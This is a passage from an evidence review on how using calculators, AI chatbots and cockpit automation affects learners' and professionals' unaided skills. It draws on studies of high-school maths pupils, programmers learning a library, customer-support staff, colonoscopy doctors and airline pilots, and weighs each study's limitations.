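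Hodgen and colleagues say that calculators improve calculation when they are an integral part of both teaching and testing. Pupils took those tests with a calculator, so the finding is not an argument against testing them without one. In the missing experiment, researchers would teach two groups in the same way, with the same calculators, and tell only one group to expect an important test without them.

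### How strong the evidence is for each condition

The strongest evidence is for trying to work out an answer before looking at the calculator's. Pyke, LeFevre and Isaacs controlled how often people saw each answer, so extra exposure cannot explain why people remembered more after practising without the calculator. The classroom experiment had a similar result for pupils who knew few multiplication facts. But these experiments involved simple facts and lasted no more than a class period or a 90-minute session, so we can only guess that the same habit would preserve a complex skill for years.

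The second condition is learning the skill before using a calculator. The classroom experiment supports this, and it is consistent with the calculator trials, in which most pupils had already done a good deal of arithmetic by hand. The comparisons between countries add little evidence. The English and Australian projects are evidence against making it a strict rule, because their pupils used calculators early and still became good at mental arithmetic.

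The condition I would rank third is teaching mental methods and estimation alongside the calculator. The two projects lasted for years and come closest to testing a whole way of working with calculators, so they are more relevant to a workplace than a single lesson is. But it is impossible to tell how much of the benefit came from the mental arithmetic, the calculators or the extra support for teachers.

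Unaided tests come last because the evidence shows that tests change teaching, but does not show that removing the calculator from a test preserves skill. They are still worth having, since of these measures only they would reveal that the others had failed.

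## Learners given AI: school mathematics, programming and customer support

A chatbot can do a whole problem, whereas a calculator does only one step, so a learner who relies on a chatbot may get almost no practice. In a large trial at a Turkish high school, pupils who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did worse on the following exam than pupils who had only books and notes. Programmers who used an AI assistant to learn an unfamiliar tool also learned less on average than those without one, and the gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code. But pupils whose chatbot gave only hints did about as well on the exam as pupils without a chatbot, and customer-support staff seem to have kept some of the gains they had made with AI when the system was down.

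### An open chatbot and a guided one

The Turkish trial took place in autumn 2023 and involved nearly 1,000 pupils. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports that an open chatbot raised marks on practice problems by 48% and a guided one by 127%. On the unaided exam, pupils who had used the open chatbot scored 17% lower than the control group. PNAS published the study in 2025, and an earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the trial in detail.

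The school had placed most pupils in classes at random, and the researchers assigned each class to one of the two chatbots or to a control group. Four 90-minute sessions covered about 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session, a teacher went over a topic on the board. Pupils then worked through practice problems with their books and notes, and those in the chatbot groups also had a laptop. Afterwards, everyone took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and the marks for both counted towards pupils' grades.

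Both chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, but with different instructions. The open chatbot had the text of the problem and instructions to help the pupil solve it while carefully following the pupil's requests. A pupil who asked for the answer usually got one. The guided chatbot also had the correct solution, a teacher-written list of common mistakes, and instructions never to give the full solution. It had to ask what the pupil had already tried and then offer as little help as possible.

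One problem asked for the equation of the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The open chatbot might give the answer, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0. The guided chatbot would ask what the pupil knew about the slopes of parallel lines. If she took the slope to be 2 from the equation as written, the chatbot would warn her that the equation was not yet in the form that shows the slope, which is 2/3. She would then have to write y − 3 = (2/3)(x + 2) and simplify it, with another hint if she got stuck.

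| Average mark out of 100 | Books and notes only | Open chatbot | Guided chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice problems, with the chatbot | 28.4 | 42.1 | 64.5 |
| Exam, without the chatbot | 32.1 | 26.7 | 31.7 |

*Marks in Bastani and colleagues' trial. The chatbot figures are the control group's average plus the estimated effect of each chatbot.*

The 17% loss is a little over five marks out of 100, an effect size of about −0.2 (95% confidence interval roughly −0.35 to −0.04). Ellington's figure for computation in mixed classes with calculators was +0.08, so the open chatbot seems to have done more harm than a calculator did in the average class. The interval is more trustworthy than many from the calculator trials because the researchers accounted for assigning whole classes rather than individual students.

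The confidence interval for the guided chatbot's effect on exam marks runs from about −0.11 to +0.08, so any harm was probably small. But this chatbot more than doubled practice marks without improving exam marks. Pupils learned about as much from their books and notes. It is also unclear which safeguard prevented the loss, because the guided chatbot, unlike the open one, was both supplied with the correct solution and designed to withhold it. An employer could copy the second safeguard more easily than the first, since people at work often use AI on problems that nobody has solved yet.

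Pupils overestimated how much the chatbots had taught them. Those with the open chatbot did worse on the exam but did not think they had done worse or learned less. Those with the guided chatbot thought they had done significantly better than they would have without it, but they had not. Undergraduates who practised with a calculator were similarly overconfident in the experiment by Pyke, LeFevre and Isaacs.

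### Copying wrong answers

The open chatbot was often wrong, so the researchers could indirectly test whether pupils checked its answers. When they asked it for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times, it was right 51% of the time. Most of its mistakes were in the reasoning rather than the arithmetic.

On problems the open chatbot always got right, it raised practice marks by an estimated 36 out of 100, about as much as the guided chatbot did. The gain shrank as the open chatbot's error rate rose, and the estimates imply no gain on a problem it always got wrong. Bastani and colleagues reasoned that pupils who read the solutions would catch more arithmetic errors than reasoning errors, because they knew arithmetic fairly well. But both kinds of error lowered marks by about the same amount, which suggests that many pupils were copying. The pupils' messages support this. The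 most common one was "What is the answer?", and all but a few conversations with the open chatbot included such a request.

LaCour found something similar with the rigged calculator, but these pupils had a clearer reason to care because the practice marks counted. Again, the results do not show whether the pupils lacked the mathematics to spot a mistake or did not look for one.

Bastani and colleagues think pupils did worse on the exam because they had used the chatbot as a "crutch", not because its mistakes had taught them the wrong method. They point out that the chatbot's reasoning mistakes on a practice problem had no significant effect on marks for the matching exam problem. However, on problems the chatbot always got right, the estimated exam loss was 3.5 marks instead of 5.4, and was not significant. The chatbot's errors may therefore explain part of the harm.

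This affects how well the result applies to newer models, which make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics. A better chatbot would do less harm if errors caused much of the loss. If copying caused it, a better chatbot would raise practice marks further but leave pupils just as unprepared for the exam, and the problem would be harder for teachers to see.

### Programmers learning an unfamiliar library

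In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether something similar happens to adults who learn on the job. They recruited 52 people, mostly professional or freelance programmers. More than half had been coding for at least seven years, but none had used Trio, a library of ready-made code for writing programs that do several things at once.

Each programmer had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. One program had to print a message every second while other parts of it ran, and the other had to fetch records and handle missing ones. All the programmers were given written instructions and could search the web. Half also had a chat assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could write both programs correctly if asked.

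Afterwards, all of them took a 14-question quiz without AI. Shen and Tamkin left out questions on writing code, partly because programmers can easily look up the exact wording of a command. They tested whether people could find bugs, could work out what code does, and understood the ideas behind the library, because people need these skills to supervise code that AI writes.

Anthropic, where Shen and Tamkin did the research, reports that programmers with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The effect size is −0.74, much larger than the effect in the Turkish school. But with only 26 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.3 to −0.2, so the true loss could be modest.

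The assistant did not save a significant amount of time, but it did help people finish. Everyone who had it completed both programs, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time. Some people spent so long writing questions to the assistant that they lost whatever time they had saved on coding, and one spent 11 minutes writing questions.

The gap between the groups was largest on the debugging questions, which asked people to find and explain faults. Of the questions in the trial, these came closest to testing checking skill. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result. It is also an imperfect measure of oversight, because someone answering a debugging question presumably knows there is a fault to find, while a reviewer at work has to suspect one first.

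Debugging may have suffered most because the assistant's code mostly worked the first time, so people who used it had fewer errors to practise on. The typical programmer with the assistant ran into one error while writing the two programs, compared with three for the typical programmer without it. Many of the errors were simple typing mistakes, but others came from misunderstanding Trio. For example, a programmer might start an operation that takes time and forget to tell the program to wait for it. Python then displays a warning, and the programmer has to learn how waiting works to get rid of it. The quiz tested the same ideas.

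The two groups differed least in reading code, probably because both had read a good deal of it. If reviewers learn to find faults mainly by making and fixing their own, reading an AI system's working code will not fully replace writing code themselves.

### Ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the programmers at work and sorted most of those with the assistant into six groups.

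| What the programmers did | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked the assistant to write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly asked the assistant to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
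| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Got the code first, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

*Patterns of use in Shen and Tamkin.*

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 33%, roughly half the score of programmers who had no assistant. The 12 in the other rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than programmers without one. The average loss therefore seems to come entirely from the first group.

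The people who learned most and the people who handed over all the coding began in much the same way, by having the assistant write the code, but those who learned most then asked why it worked. Retyping the code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference to quiz scores, so the extra work helped only if people thought about the code.

However, the programmers chose how to use the assistant. Someone who asks about concepts may already understand more, and someone who keeps asking for fixes may be struggling anyway, which would explain both the low score and the 31 minutes. The groups are also tiny. Shen and Tamkin would have needed to assign people to each way of working at random to show that how they used the assistant affected the results. The Turkish trial came closer, since pupils did not choose between the open and the guided chatbot, and the guided chatbot's restrictions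 prevented most of the loss.

The trial's conditions may have encouraged people to hand over the work to the AI. The researchers asked participants to finish as quickly as they could and paid everyone $150 whatever their quiz score. People learning a library for their own job would have more reason to understand it, although many of them also face deadlines. Shen and Tamkin did not test AI agents but expect them to do greater harm, since agents can complete such tasks with even less human involvement than a chat assistant.

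Several of the programmers with the assistant wrote that they had been "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding, and the group as a whole rated its own learning lower than the other group rated theirs. They were more aware of what they had missed than the Turkish pupils were. Experience might explain the difference, since a working programmer has a better idea of what it takes to know a library.

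Shen and Tamkin also had trouble keeping the comparison group away from AI. In their first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. A stricter warning reduced this only to about 25%, and they solved the problem by changing recruitment platforms and recording people's screens. If an employer has staff take an unsupervised test without AI, some could easily use it anyway, and their scores wouldn't show what they can do on their own.

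### Telling real news from fake

Deciding whether a news item is genuine is a form of checking, so experiments on misinformation come closer to an overseer's job than a mathematics exam does. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?*, showed 80 people headlines with images and asked which were real. People were right about 60% of the time at first and about 90% after discussing the items with an AI system. When they judged new items without the system, they were back at 60%, so the conversations had corrected their opinions about particular items without improving their own judgment.

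A longer study from the same group, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), followed 67 people for a month. It reports that accuracy was 21% higher on average with the AI system's help, but that unaided accuracy on new items was 15.3% lower in the fourth week than at the start. Taken at face value, this means people became worse at checking on their own after practising with AI.

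The study had no group that judged news for a month without AI, which makes it hard to blame the AI system for the decline, as Trattner (2026) points out in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*. People may have become bored, or the later items may have been harder. The decline also appeared on tests taken straight after using the system, when people may have been tired. The finding that people did not improve is more secure, since both studies support it.

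Trattner proposes a trial that would settle more of this. One group would see the AI system's verdict on a claim before deciding whether they agreed. A second would see the evidence and have to give their own answer before seeing the verdict, like pupils who attempt a sum before looking at the calculator. A third would check claims without AI, and a fourth would spend the time on something unrelated. After a delay, everyone would judge new claims unaided. The fourth group is unusual, and neither the Turkish trial nor Shen and Tamkin's had one. Without it, researchers can show that people learned less with AI than by ordinary practice, but not whether they learned anything.

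### Customer-support staff during outages

The best-known evidence that people can learn from AI is *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023). It studied 5,172 customer-support staff, mostly in the Philippines, who answered small businesses' questions about accounting and payroll software in online chats. The AI system, based on GPT-3, read each chat and suggested replies, along with links to technical documents. Staff could send a suggestion, edit it or ignore it. The developers had trained the system on past chats, giving extra weight to those of the best performers. Most of the rollout took place in late 2020 and early 2021.

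Staff resolved 15% more problems an hour with the system. The least skilled and least experienced improved by about 30%, and staff who had the system and two months in the job performed as well as those with more than six months but no system. The most skilled staff gained little speed, and the quality of their chats fell slightly. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a similar result from a later randomised trial at the Chinese company Alibaba, where an assistant raised customer ratings most for the staff who had started with the lowest ratings and reduced them for those who had started with the highest.

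These gains with the tool are not evidence of learning. But the system in the first study sometimes failed, which created an accidental test of how staff performed without it. On 10 September 2020, for example, an engineer crashed it while testing how much traffic it could handle, and for a time almost no one received suggestions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared chats during the larger outages with chats from before staff had the system.

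During outages of the AI system, staff finished chats 15% to 25% faster than they had before they got it. They were hardly any faster in outages that came after one month of use, but clearly faster in those that came after three. The improvement appeared only among staff who had followed the system's suggestions closely from the start, not among those who had often ignored them. This is consistent with staff learning from the suggestions.

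The evidence has serious weaknesses. Outages were rare, so the estimates are imprecise. Chats during outages also seem likely to have differed from other chats, because staff apparently gained more speed during outages than the 10% to 15% they gained when the system was working, and it would be odd if they did better without it. Staff who followed the suggestions closely may also have been keener to learn in general.

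The outages also tested a narrower skill than an overseer needs. The researchers had no record of whether individual chats solved the customer's problem, so they measured only how long the chats took, and a hasty answer can shorten a chat as well as a better one can. They also didn't test whether staff noticed bad suggestions. This is of some concern because the most skilled staff came to follow the suggestions more often, and their use of them rose as quickly as everyone else's, even though the quality of their work was slipping. They may have found it easier to accept an adequate reply than to write a better one.

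### Why support staff may have learned more

The difference is probably due in part to what the AI system gave learners. The suggested replies showed customer support staff how an expert would talk to a customer, which was the skill they needed to learn. A new employee who keeps sending a good opening question will eventually remember to ask it. The answer 2x − 3y + 13 = 0 doesn't help a pupil with the next problem, because the pupil needs the method. This could explain why the support staff who followed the suggestions most closely learned most, while the programmers who handed everything over to the AI learned little.

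Support staff also saw how customers responded to each suggestion they sent. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, staff who ignored a suggestion did not see how a customer would have reacted to it. A pupil who copied an answer got no such feedback before the exam, and a programmer whose copied code ran correctly learned that it worked but not why.

The support staff also kept practising unaided, because 30% to 40% of chats came with no suggestions even when the system was working normally. Pupils in the calculator trials likewise continued to do arithmetic by hand as well as using calculators. The Turkish pupils, by contrast, could ask the open chatbot about every practice problem, and the programmers could hand both of their programs over to the AI.

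The alternative to AI also differed in each case. The Turkish control group spent the time solving problems from books and notes, and the programmers without an assistant spent it fixing their own errors. Both are good ways to learn. The support staff's previous training consisted of short weekly meetings with managers, who often told them only that their figures were poor. An AI system is more likely to improve on those meetings than on an hour of well-designed practice.

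These explanations are guesses, because the three studies differed in too many ways. The result may also come partly from measuring speed instead of correctness. If the support staff had taken a test on diagnosing software problems, their results might have been closer to the programmers'.

The other experiments Trattner reviews had mixed results. In one, people did better on a changing decision task while they had an AI system's help, and were neither better nor worse afterwards. In another, on recommending exercises, people learned more when the system's explanations contrasted its choice with an alternative. But in randomised experiments on mathematics and reading, people who had briefly used AI did worse on their own afterwards and gave up more easily. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation (2026)* similarly describes unaided ability as unchanged or reduced after AI use, depending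 heavily on how people interact with the system.

### From an hour to thirty months

Most of these tests took place within minutes of the practice. The Turkish pupils took each exam in the same 90-minute session as the practice, and Shen and Tamkin's whole experiment lasted about an hour. Losses measured this soon might fade as people catch up, or grow as they fall further behind with each new topic. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) note in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* that early studies of AI do not establish a lasting decline after people stop using it.

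The results are also evidence of never-skilling rather than deskilling. Pupils who used the open chatbot learned less than the control group but did not necessarily know less than when they started, and the programmers had no knowledge of Trio to lose.

The longest study that Trattner describes, a working paper by Strömberg and colleagues, covers 30 months and 26,811 secondary pupils in China. They estimate that pupils who began using AI got higher marks on homework but lower marks on closed-book exams, and later did worse on entrance exams. This matches the pattern in the Turkish school, over a period long enough to matter for a career. But the pupils began using AI at different times, and nobody assigned them to it at random. The estimates depend on the assumption that early users would otherwise have progressed like later ones, which may be wrong if, for example, pupils turned to AI because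 they were starting to struggle.

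## Experienced professionals: endoscopists and airline pilots

Most people who oversee AI today were already good at the work when the tool arrived, so their main risk is losing skill. Studies of doctors and pilots are better evidence on that risk than the calculator trials. After four Polish clinics introduced an AI system, experienced doctors found fewer precancerous growths when working without it than they had before. However, other things changed at the same time, and two later studies found no lasting decline. Airline pilots who rely on automation seem to keep much of their ability to steer by hand, but they have more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. Their precision depends more on how recently they have flown than on the length of their careers.

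### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible camera into the bowel and inspects the lining while slowly withdrawing it. The doctor looks mainly for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and removes any they find. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen as the camera passes them.

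Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four clinics that introduced such software in November and December 2021 as part of a larger trial. The software came on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. They left out each clinic's first 100 procedures after the software arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

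Before they had the software, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies, or 28.4%. After they began using it, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 colonoscopies they did without it, or 22.4%. The rate fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the two groups of patients were comparable, about one patient in 17 had adenomas that the doctors missed but would previously have found.

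| Clinic | Before AI | After AI arrived, in procedures without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% |

*Adenoma detection rates in Budzyń and colleagues' study. The last column is calculated from the published totals.*

The rate fell at every clinic, but most of the fall came from the two clinics that started highest. Budzyń and colleagues accept that regression to the mean could be part of the reason, since a clinic will probably do less well after an unusually good three months. This could explain why the rate fell further at some clinics than at others, but it is a weaker explanation for the overall fall, because nobody chose the four clinics for their good results that autumn.

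The fall was also much larger among the five female doctors (from 37.5% to 22.4%) than among the 14 male doctors (from 25.2% to 22.4%). There is no obvious reason why AI would affect women more. With so few doctors, a handful of people at one or two clinics could account for much of the result.

### What else changed at the clinics

The patients differed slightly before and after. The later group included more men (45% instead of 38%), and more patients had sedation. Budzyń and colleagues reply that both changes should have raised the detection rate, which makes the fall more striking. Their reply is convincing about men, who are more likely to have adenomas, but less so about sedation, which made no significant difference in their own data. The later patients were also slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and younger people have fewer adenomas.

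When Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after the software arrived. But they used only two age groups, under 60 and 60 or older, and they did not know why 37% of the patients had come for a colonoscopy. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks some differences between the groups probably remained after the adjustment.

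Another objection is that the doctors may have been busier, and so more tired or hurried. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382 including those with AI. The increase came mainly from Poland's decision to suspend its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. These figures leave out the screening procedures that stopped, so total workload may have risen much less than they suggest. The change in patients may be a bigger problem, since those from the waiting list could have differed from earlier patients in ways the records did not capture.

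Withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the lining while removing the scope, would help show whether doctors were hurrying. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on it, which they list as a limitation of the study.

With the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, down from 28.4% before it was introduced, although the difference was not significant. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by about a fifth, from 36.7% to 44.7%. A similar increase at the Polish clinics would have raised the rate from 28.4% to about 34%. Whatever lowered detection on days without AI therefore seems to have lowered it on AI days too. A change in patients would have this effect, but so would a decline in the doctors' own searching, because the software can only mark what the doctor brings into view.

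Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because doctors in the comparison groups had also been using it and may have been performing below their usual level. A later American study makes this less likely as a general explanation. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes the study, which analysed more than 334,000 colonoscopies and compared 42 veterans' facilities that received AI devices with 97 control facilities. Detection rose significantly with the devices, even though most doctors at the control facilities had presumably not been using them.

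Critics also argue that a genuine loss of skill is hard to reconcile with the study's secondary outcomes, because neither the number of adenomas per colonoscopy nor the detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, fell significantly (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*). But the number of adenomas per colonoscopy did fall, from 0.54 to 0.43. That drop of about a fifth is the same as for the main outcome, and it narrowly missed significance.

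The average number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy stayed at about 0.06. But these growths are rare, and the confidence interval includes a fall of a fifth. The study was too small to show whether doctors missed more of the growths that matter most.

Three letters about the study appeared in December 2025. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call the study "hypothesis-generating" and ask for rigorous trials to find out whether the effect is genuine. They do not return to the differences between patients or the missing withdrawal times. I think the result is a reason to look for deskilling elsewhere, but it is too weak to show that AI caused the fall.

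### Lost skill or changed habits

Even if AI caused the fall, it probably didn't do so by depriving the doctors of practice. In the three months after the software arrived, they did at least 648 colonoscopies without it, compared with 795 in the three months before. They also did hundreds with it. Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that the doctors may have changed their habits instead.

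An experiment by Troya and colleagues shows how this might happen. They tracked doctors' eyes and found that the doctors looked around the screen less when detection software was on. In one of the letters, Levartovsky and Kopylov suggest that doctors with AI wait for the software to mark something instead of searching systematically. A doctor used to waiting for marks might still search less thoroughly when the software is off. Budzyń and colleagues similarly suggest that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and focused when they have to decide without it.

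In another of the letters, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favourable interpretation. They argue that doctors with a reliable tool may sensibly redirect their attention, spending less effort on scanning each frame and more on exposing the whole lining or deciding what to do about a growth. This becomes dangerous only if nobody preserves the abilities that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. But Budzyń and colleagues did not measure where the doctors looked, so it is unclear whether the doctors redirected their attention or were just less attentive.

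A doctor who has stopped searching carefully might start again as soon as somebody points it out, but one who can no longer recognise a flat, pale adenoma would need retraining.

### Later studies in Japan and Norway

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at a Japanese hospital from 2021 to 2023. The hospital installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms, and the doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. Detection without AI did not decline over the three years. It improved among doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the hospital installed the software, and stayed about the same among those with lower rates.

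This is evidence against a steady loss of skill, but the doctors may have improved over the three years for other reasons, which could mask some harm caused by the AI. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the results reassuring but notes that the research team included people who had developed the software.

Unexpectedly, doctors in the Japanese study also found 31 invasive cancers in the group without AI and only 16 in the group with it. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, suggest that the software may distract doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura answers that the cancers averaged about two centimetres across, so software that helps mainly with small growths was unlikely to affect whether doctors saw them. He thinks the patients probably differed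 in some way the researchers had not measured. That is plausible, but it is also a reason to doubt how well the researchers matched the patients.

The Norwegian trial is a better test of whether AI leaves lasting harm. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often doctors found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel lining) of five millimetres or more.

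| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

*Share of colonoscopies with at least one polyp of five millimetres or more, in Pedersen and colleagues.*

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Their rate after losing it looks higher than at the start, but the three doctors who started with the lowest rates did very few of the later colonoscopies. The difference almost disappeared once the researchers allowed for which doctor did each examination. The experienced doctors hardly changed. Three did better at the end than at the beginning, and three did worse.

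The trial does not rule out a modest loss among the experienced doctors. Their odds ratio for finding a polyp after AI, compared with before, has a confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. At the lower end, their rate would have fallen from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large a drop as in Poland.

The two results could also both be right. Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors after removing the AI altogether, while the Polish doctors were still switching between days with and without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary and disappear once the AI is removed. A temporary effect would fit a change of habit better than a loss of skill.

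Another possible reason is that the experienced Norwegian doctors got no measurable benefit from the AI, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose much skill. The trial also excluded polyps smaller than five millimetres, so it would not have detected doctors getting worse at spotting them.

Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian study, says researchers need more studies to confirm the phenomenon (Lenharo, 2026, *Is AI ruining our skills?*). So far, the evidence is consistent with a short-term fall in unaided performance while people alternate between working with and without AI. There is little sign of a lasting loss, but no trial has yet followed experienced doctors through years of using AI in every procedure.

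### What pilots keep and what they lose

Airline pilots have supervised automation for much longer. An airliner's autopilot moves the controls. A separate system, the flight director, calculates where the aircraft should point and displays instructions the pilot can follow by hand. A map display shows the aircraft's position. Without these aids, the pilot has to use basic instruments to work out where the aircraft is and what it should do next.

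Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots flew routine and unusual situations with varying levels of automation. In one condition the automation flew the aircraft, in another the pilots steered by hand, and in a third they steered by hand without the flight director. According to Werfelman (2015), in *Use It or Lose It*, the researchers looked for significant departures from the correct speed, altitude or course. They also asked the pilots what they were thinking about as they flew.

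The pilots mostly kept their ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more frequent and more serious problems tracking their position without the map, deciding which navigational step came next, and recognising that an instrument had failed. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating a mental picture of the flight was "flat-out intellectual work".

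Suppose a pilot has to turn towards the runway at a certain distance from a radio beacon. He can see the turn coming on a map, but without one he has to read the direction and distance of the beacon, picture where that puts the aircraft, and remember what to do at the turning point. He may hold his altitude and heading perfectly and still fly past the turn. If the instrument showing the direction has frozen, he will notice only if he has some idea of what it should show.

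The shop assistant with the calculator needed a rough answer for the same reason. Bainbridge worried that both manual control and knowledge would fade from lack of use. In Casner's simulator, manual control held up better than she might have feared, and pilots had trouble mainly with knowledge and attention.

Casner and colleagues also found that pilots who thought more often about unrelated things while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these mental tasks. They suggest that keeping such skills may depend on how actively pilots follow what the automation is doing. A pilot who keeps predicting the next turn is still practising, even with the autopilot on. The study does not show that daydreaming caused the worse performance, because pilots who find navigation hard may also be less inclined to follow it when they don't have to.

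A more basic limitation is that Casner and colleagues did not test the same pilots earlier in their careers or compare them with pilots who had flown without automation. Pilots may always have found it harder to track their position from basic instruments than to steer. The difference may also reflect practice, since many pilots still steer by hand during take-off and landing but seldom fly without a map.

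Other evidence suggests that mental skills fade faster than physical ones. Casner and colleagues cite older research in which the cognitive parts of flying deteriorated after about four months without practice, while hand-eye skills needed less practice to maintain. According to Gan and Gan, a 1998 meta-analysis by Winfred Arthur and colleagues found that people lost unused cognitive skills faster than physical ones, and that tasks requiring accuracy suffered more than other tasks.

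In Arthur's meta-analysis, people who had not used a skill for more than a year performed worse by an average of about 1.4 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person would then do worse than about 92% of the same group had done before the break. But these studies usually teach people a skill and test them again after a gap. An expert with decades of practice may lose less, and someone who supervises the work every day has not stopped using the skill completely.

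Some tasks are so rare that people get hardly any practice at them in ordinary work. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021) gives the example of soldiers, who have to stay ready for tasks they may never perform for real. Pilots have a similar problem with recognising a failed instrument. Even a pilot who flew every day without automation would seldom meet one, so going back to manual flying would not provide enough practice by itself.

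### Recent practice and total experience

Pilots' ability to fly by hand can deteriorate too. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, asked 30 airline pilots to fly five basic manoeuvres on instruments without automation. The pilots believed they were still highly skilled, but their performance on all five was below the standard for an American airline transport pilot certificate. Those who held the certificate must once have met that standard, so they had presumably got worse. Like the students who practised with a calculator and the pupils who used chatbots, the pilots misjudged their unaided ability.

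Haslbeck and Hörmann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, studied why some pilots fly more precisely than others. They picked 126 airline pilots at random and had them fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. The pilots followed needles showing how far the aircraft was from the correct path to the runway, without a flight director to show them how to correct any deviation. The researchers compared captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul fleets.

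Long-haul pilots flew less precisely. They make only a few flights a month and use automation for most of each one, so they get little practice at landing by hand. Recent practice was a better predictor of precision than total flying experience or time since flight school. In an earlier paper, *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots* (2014), Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues tested 57 Airbus pilots on a 45-minute approach and landing. They also found that practice and training made a significant difference.

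These results do not necessarily contradict Casner's. A pilot can become slightly worse at following the needles without straying far enough for Casner's team to count it as a significant error. Hand control may therefore lose precision first but remain good enough for most flights. Casner's pilots had more serious trouble with navigation and failed instruments.

Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) likewise linked manual handling in a simulator to recent flying experience, according to Gan and Gan. None of these researchers assigned pilots to fly more or less often. Long-haul and short-haul pilots may differ in other ways, and pilots who are good at flying by hand may enjoy it and do it more often. Still, it is hard to see why recent flying would predict performance better than experience over a whole career unless practice mattered. Haslbeck and Hörmann recommend extra training for long-haul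 crews, or rotating them through short-haul flying more often.

Lenharo describes a 2018 study in which Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues examined accountants who had used an automated system, not based on AI, for more than a decade. When the accountants lost the system, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. They had worked as accountants the whole time, but that had not been enough to preserve their ability to do those tasks.

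An employer choosing people to review a machine's work should therefore ask when they last did the task themselves, as well as how long they have been in the profession. In manual flying, someone with less experience who has practised recently may be more precise than a veteran who has not. But recent practice may not be enough. The Polish doctors did hundreds of colonoscopies without AI in the same months as they used it. If AI did cause the fall in their detection rate, doing the procedure without it was not enough to keep them searching as carefully as they had before the software arrived.

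## How far the calculator record carries over to AI

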